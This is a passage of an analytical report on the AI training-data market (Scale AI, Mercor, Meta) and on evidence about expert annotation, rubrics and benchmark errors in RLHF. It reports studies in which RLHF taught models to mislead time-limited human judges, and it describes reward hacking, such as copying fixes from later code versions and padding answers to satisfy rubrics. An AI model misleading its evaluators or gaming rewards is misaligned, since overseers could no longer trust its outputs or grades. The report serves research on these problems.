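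Meta's spending could explain how Scale grew while customers that compete with Meta left. Meta's commitment of $450 million a year is more than twice what Google had planned to spend in 2025. Simplify's *Scale AI*, citing a Forbes estimate, puts Meta's yearly commitment at nearly half of Scale's sales, which is consistent with the $450 million figure. If Meta had previously spent much less, its additional purchases could have more than replaced Google's, but there is no public figure for Meta's earlier spending to test this. Scale's second business, which builds AI applications for companies and governments, also grew quickly, and Droege put its revenue at $200 million to $300 million.

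Before Meta's investment, Scale expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, but it fell about $1 billion short. Google had planned to spend only $200 million, and OpenAI spent far less than Google, so even if both had paid nothing all year, that would explain less than half of the shortfall. Scale had also missed earlier sales and profit goals, according to Capital Brief, so the target was probably too ambitious even without the deal. Meanwhile, Mercor's revenue grew about thirty-six-fold, so Scale was falling behind in a fast-growing market.

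### Scale in late 2026

Scale increasingly markets itself as a builder of AI applications. Francis deSouza, previously Google Cloud's chief operating officer, replaced Droege as chief executive in August 2026. The company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Its customers include the Mayo Clinic, BP and the law firm Simpson Thacher, and in October it announced an office in Dubai, as Combs reported in *Scale AI establishes Dubai office* (2026).

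Scale's government work has grown too. In May, the Pentagon expanded a $100 million agreement with Scale to $500 million, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The $500 million is a cap on spending, so Scale may receive much less.

The data business continues, but in December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves frontier labs. Scale said it was still investing in the business and was restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) puts Scale's full-time staff at about 1,300 by mid-2026, down from about 1,500 at the time of the deal, and names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team helps. Those two labs may have continued or resumed some work with Scale, or the article may be describing Scale's traditional customers.

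Wang's position hasn't become easier for Meta's competitors to accept, since Scale AI (2026) described him as chairman of the board when it announced deSouza's appointment. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), Scale says it has turned down revenue by refusing to sell data to Chinese labs, because such data reveals where American AI is heading. OpenAI and Google could similarly argue that using a vendor half-owned by Meta would reveal to Meta where their own AI is heading.

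### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026, a breach at Mercor gave Meta reason to worry about its own secrets. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to language models, and apparently used it to get into Mercor's systems. The breach may have exposed several labs' training methods, as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). It led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Wired first reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor* describes the pause as indefinite.

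Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, so one break-in could put all three at risk even if no rival lab owned any of Mercor. Moving from Scale to an independent vendor removes a competitor's influence over the company that holds the data, but it doesn't make the data harder to steal. Hiring labellers in-house would reduce the number of outside companies with access, and Mercor's Brendan Foody told Reuters in June 2025 that many labs wanted to do so for security.

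The other labs reacted less drastically than Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated the breach, but OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running and said its users' data had not been affected, according to Benzinga. Mercor's revenue kept rising through the summer and autumn.

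## Did paying experts improve RLHF and the quality of the data?

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice on equal budgets, once with data from domain experts and once with data from crowdworkers. The budgets should be equal because experts cost much more. At Mercor's rates in autumn 2025, $85,000 would buy 1,000 hours from its average contractor or about 5,300 hours from the people tagging Instagram videos at $16 an hour. The test would also need a reliable way to score the two models, such as questions with known answers or review by specialists with plenty of time, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool an ordinary judge.

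None of the experiments below makes that comparison, but they do show how well people judge AI answers and which uses of expert work train a model best. Experts' knowledge seems to have helped most when it went into reference answers and grading criteria. Much less evidence supports paying experts simply to compare more answers.

### Judges with too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when human judgment is unreliable. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and people judged the models' output before and after RLHF. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

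Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, worked with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more money than wrong ones.

RLHF made people approve the models' answers more often but barely made the answers more correct. People also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

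| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple software tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second case, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

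The programming result shows how this can happen. In a pilot, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test the judge wrote. The code was also harder to read, so judges had to rely even more on their tests.

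In the second case, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing even though the reward model learned from people who had no time limit. But a reward model only approximates the judgments it learns from, and the final judges had just three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. That result favours using experts to establish the right answer in advance over asking them for a quick verdict.

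### Better comparisons from the same people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested ways to improve preference comparisons. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each checked set.

The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer required. It reached 74.2 under the full protocol, in which annotators had to check facts with a search engine, could consult AI models, and had an AI run any code, but made the final decision themselves.

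Before this checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be. In a separate test, human checking added 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for AI judges working alone.

Buying more labels helped less than curating them. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the starting model, but about 290,000 curated ones were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

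Liu and colleagues didn't vary the annotators' expertise. Their tools included AI models specialised in mathematics and code, which may have supplied some of a specialist's knowledge. A lab deciding whether to hire more expensive annotators or give its annotators better tools therefore has good evidence only for better tools, and that evidence mainly concerns reward models. The team warns that higher scores on the best-known reward-model benchmark often don't carry over to other tests, so it used several.

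### Physicians' criteria as a training signal

Rubrics make better use of expert knowledge than an overall score does, at least in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and compared the results on held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from an AI grader | 23.9% |
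| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics beat a single overall score by almost 11 points, but AI-written rubrics did about as well when the AI had a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference between them means little, since a very similar recipe elsewhere in the paper scored 37.2%. A lab might therefore pay a physician for one good answer and use a model to turn it into criteria. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells expert data, so this finding runs against their employer's commercial interest.

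The AI-written rubrics scored about four points lower without a reference answer, which is roughly how much the expert's answer added. Expert answers were much less useful as demonstrations, which produced the lowest score in the table.

HealthBench probably overstates the benefit of these methods, because it also grades with physicians' rubrics. In a larger experiment with AI-written rubrics, the best version showed a relative improvement over using an overall mark of up to 31% on HealthBench but only 7% on GPQA Diamond, which is scored against an answer key.

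Physicians may still be better at predicting dangerous mistakes. Removing the pitfalls from AI-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires human intuition and knowledge of the field. A generic list could easily omit an error like the advice to stop warfarin in the earlier example.

### How far physicians agree

Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found 55% to 75% agreement among physicians, and the same range between physicians and the AI grader. The grader agreed with physicians roughly as often as they agreed with each other, which was not very often.

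By a simpler count, physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. Agreement of about 78% sounds better than it is. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of

(0.78 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.37,

well below the 0.59 between experts on PRBench's law and finance tasks.

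Stricter hiring wouldn't do much to reduce disagreement among physicians. Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. They also found no benefit when physicians graded within their own specialty, but they had to infer specialties and could have missed a benefit.

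Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by about two and a half, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of its variation. Most of the variation depended on the particular case in ways the researchers couldn't predict. Physicians disagreed mainly over borderline answers.

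### Errors that experts missed

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each with tests that check whether a model has fixed a bug in real software. Three engineers independently reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks the company re-examined.

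OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests cause failures, so a sample chosen this way was bound to contain a high proportion of them. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the description. A model trained on such tasks would lose reward for correct solutions.

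OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Because this figure covers the whole public set, it should be compared with the 16.4% figure, not the 59.4% one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, accepted only questions that leading AI models failed. This created a selection problem, because a model can fail when a question is hard but will also fail when the official answer is wrong.

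Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Filtering out the questions models solve leaves 190 sound ones and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the exam is faulty. If better models solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of them remain and more than half of the exam is faulty, even though the experts were just as careful. A lab that pays for questions its model can't answer has the same problem, and it gets worse as the model improves.

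Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had about five minutes per question. The research organisation FutureHouse later checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Published findings often conflict in these two fields, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole exam. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall, with estimates of 18% and 25% for biology, chemistry and health. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning.

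*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, keeping 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed ambiguous wording or notation, so the roughly three quarters of questions that were revised or left as uncertain were not necessarily all wrong. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original statement or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, between a sixth and a third of the exam had such an error. This inference is rough, but FutureHouse's figure falls within the range.

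Neither benchmark is a sample of what vendors sell. Labs keep their purchased training data private, so outsiders can't check whether it is cleaner.

### How buyers try to control quality

One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard." Managing them and checking their work was harder, and several people they consulted described quality as the main obstacle to growth. One researcher worried that contractors were just using AI to do the work, in which case a lab would be paying for human expertise and getting text it could have generated itself. Vendors forbid contractors from using AI this way, but short deadlines encourage it.

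A second expert can check a task by solving it without seeing the answer. In the hypothetical exam above, this would catch most of the wrong answers. It can also show that a task is feasible when the model never succeeds. Buyers typically want a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that nobody has solved may be impossible.

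Thorough checking takes many people. OpenAI's audit used at least six engineers per task, and another team rechecked any problem the engineers found. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose corrections independently before a third group decided. Clear instructions are cheaper, and the Skywork results suggest they help, though tools helped more in that experiment.

The people Barber and Denain consulted were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might find the fix in a later version of the project and copy it. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

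Models can also exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in medical training and reports weaker forms of the same patterns on HealthBench. It links the difference in strength to the mix of criteria. About 90% of the criteria in its own rubrics rewarded something an answer included, compared with 76% in HealthBench, which had more criteria for things an answer should avoid. A model can satisfy a list of desirable points by adding more material, so penalties for harmful or irrelevant statements probably make a rubric harder to exploit.

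### What a faulty task costs

Most tasks for RL environments cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The environment is sold separately, at around $20,000 for a copy of a simple website and, by one interviewee's estimate, about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

The computing can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate it as follows:

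500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run.

Using the same task five times brings the total to $2,400. The three work at Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks, so they benefit if labs decide that expensive tasks are worth buying. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast for a year ahead. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which would make the total $480. The $15 figure was the public price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above what a lab pays to run its own model.

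Their argument can be tested with a hypothetical choice between a $200 task and a $1,000 task. Suppose 5% of the expensive tasks are faulty. With $2,400 of computing each, a sound expensive task costs

($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.95 ≈ $3,580.

The cheap task costs $2,600 including computing, so it is the better buy as long as fewer than about 27% of such tasks are faulty. That threshold rises to about 56% if computing costs $480, and would be 81% if computing were free. Careful work is therefore more worthwhile when training is more expensive, but cheap tasks can still be the better buy if their error rate is moderate.

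This calculation treats a faulty task as merely useless. If no attempt can pass, a lab can drop the task after one run and lose $480 of computing instead of $2,400. A task that rewards wrong answers is worse, because the model learns from them. Erdil and colleagues also predict that labs will raise spending on tasks and computing in proportion. Their argument shows that the two depend on each other, but not that labs should spend similar amounts on both.

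### What changed in RLHF

Preference comparisons became one input among several. They remain useful for qualities such as tone, where people can recognise what they prefer but can't define it. For specialist work, people came to apply much of their judgment before training begins, by writing the tasks, reference answers and grading criteria.

Software or another model then applies that judgment to every attempt, which also multiplies any mistakes. In Mechanize's example, a task is used five times with 64 attempts each time, so one wrong answer key produces 320 unreliable grades. A mistaken preference comparison has less effect because the reward model averages over thousands of comparisons.

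Experts can judge more answers than non-experts can, but not all of them. The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left uncertain include cases where experts couldn't resolve their disagreement or the team lacked the necessary knowledge. AI assistance may help people judge more answers by breaking a problem into parts or pointing out possible errors. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such methods on the subtle, misleading errors that matter most.
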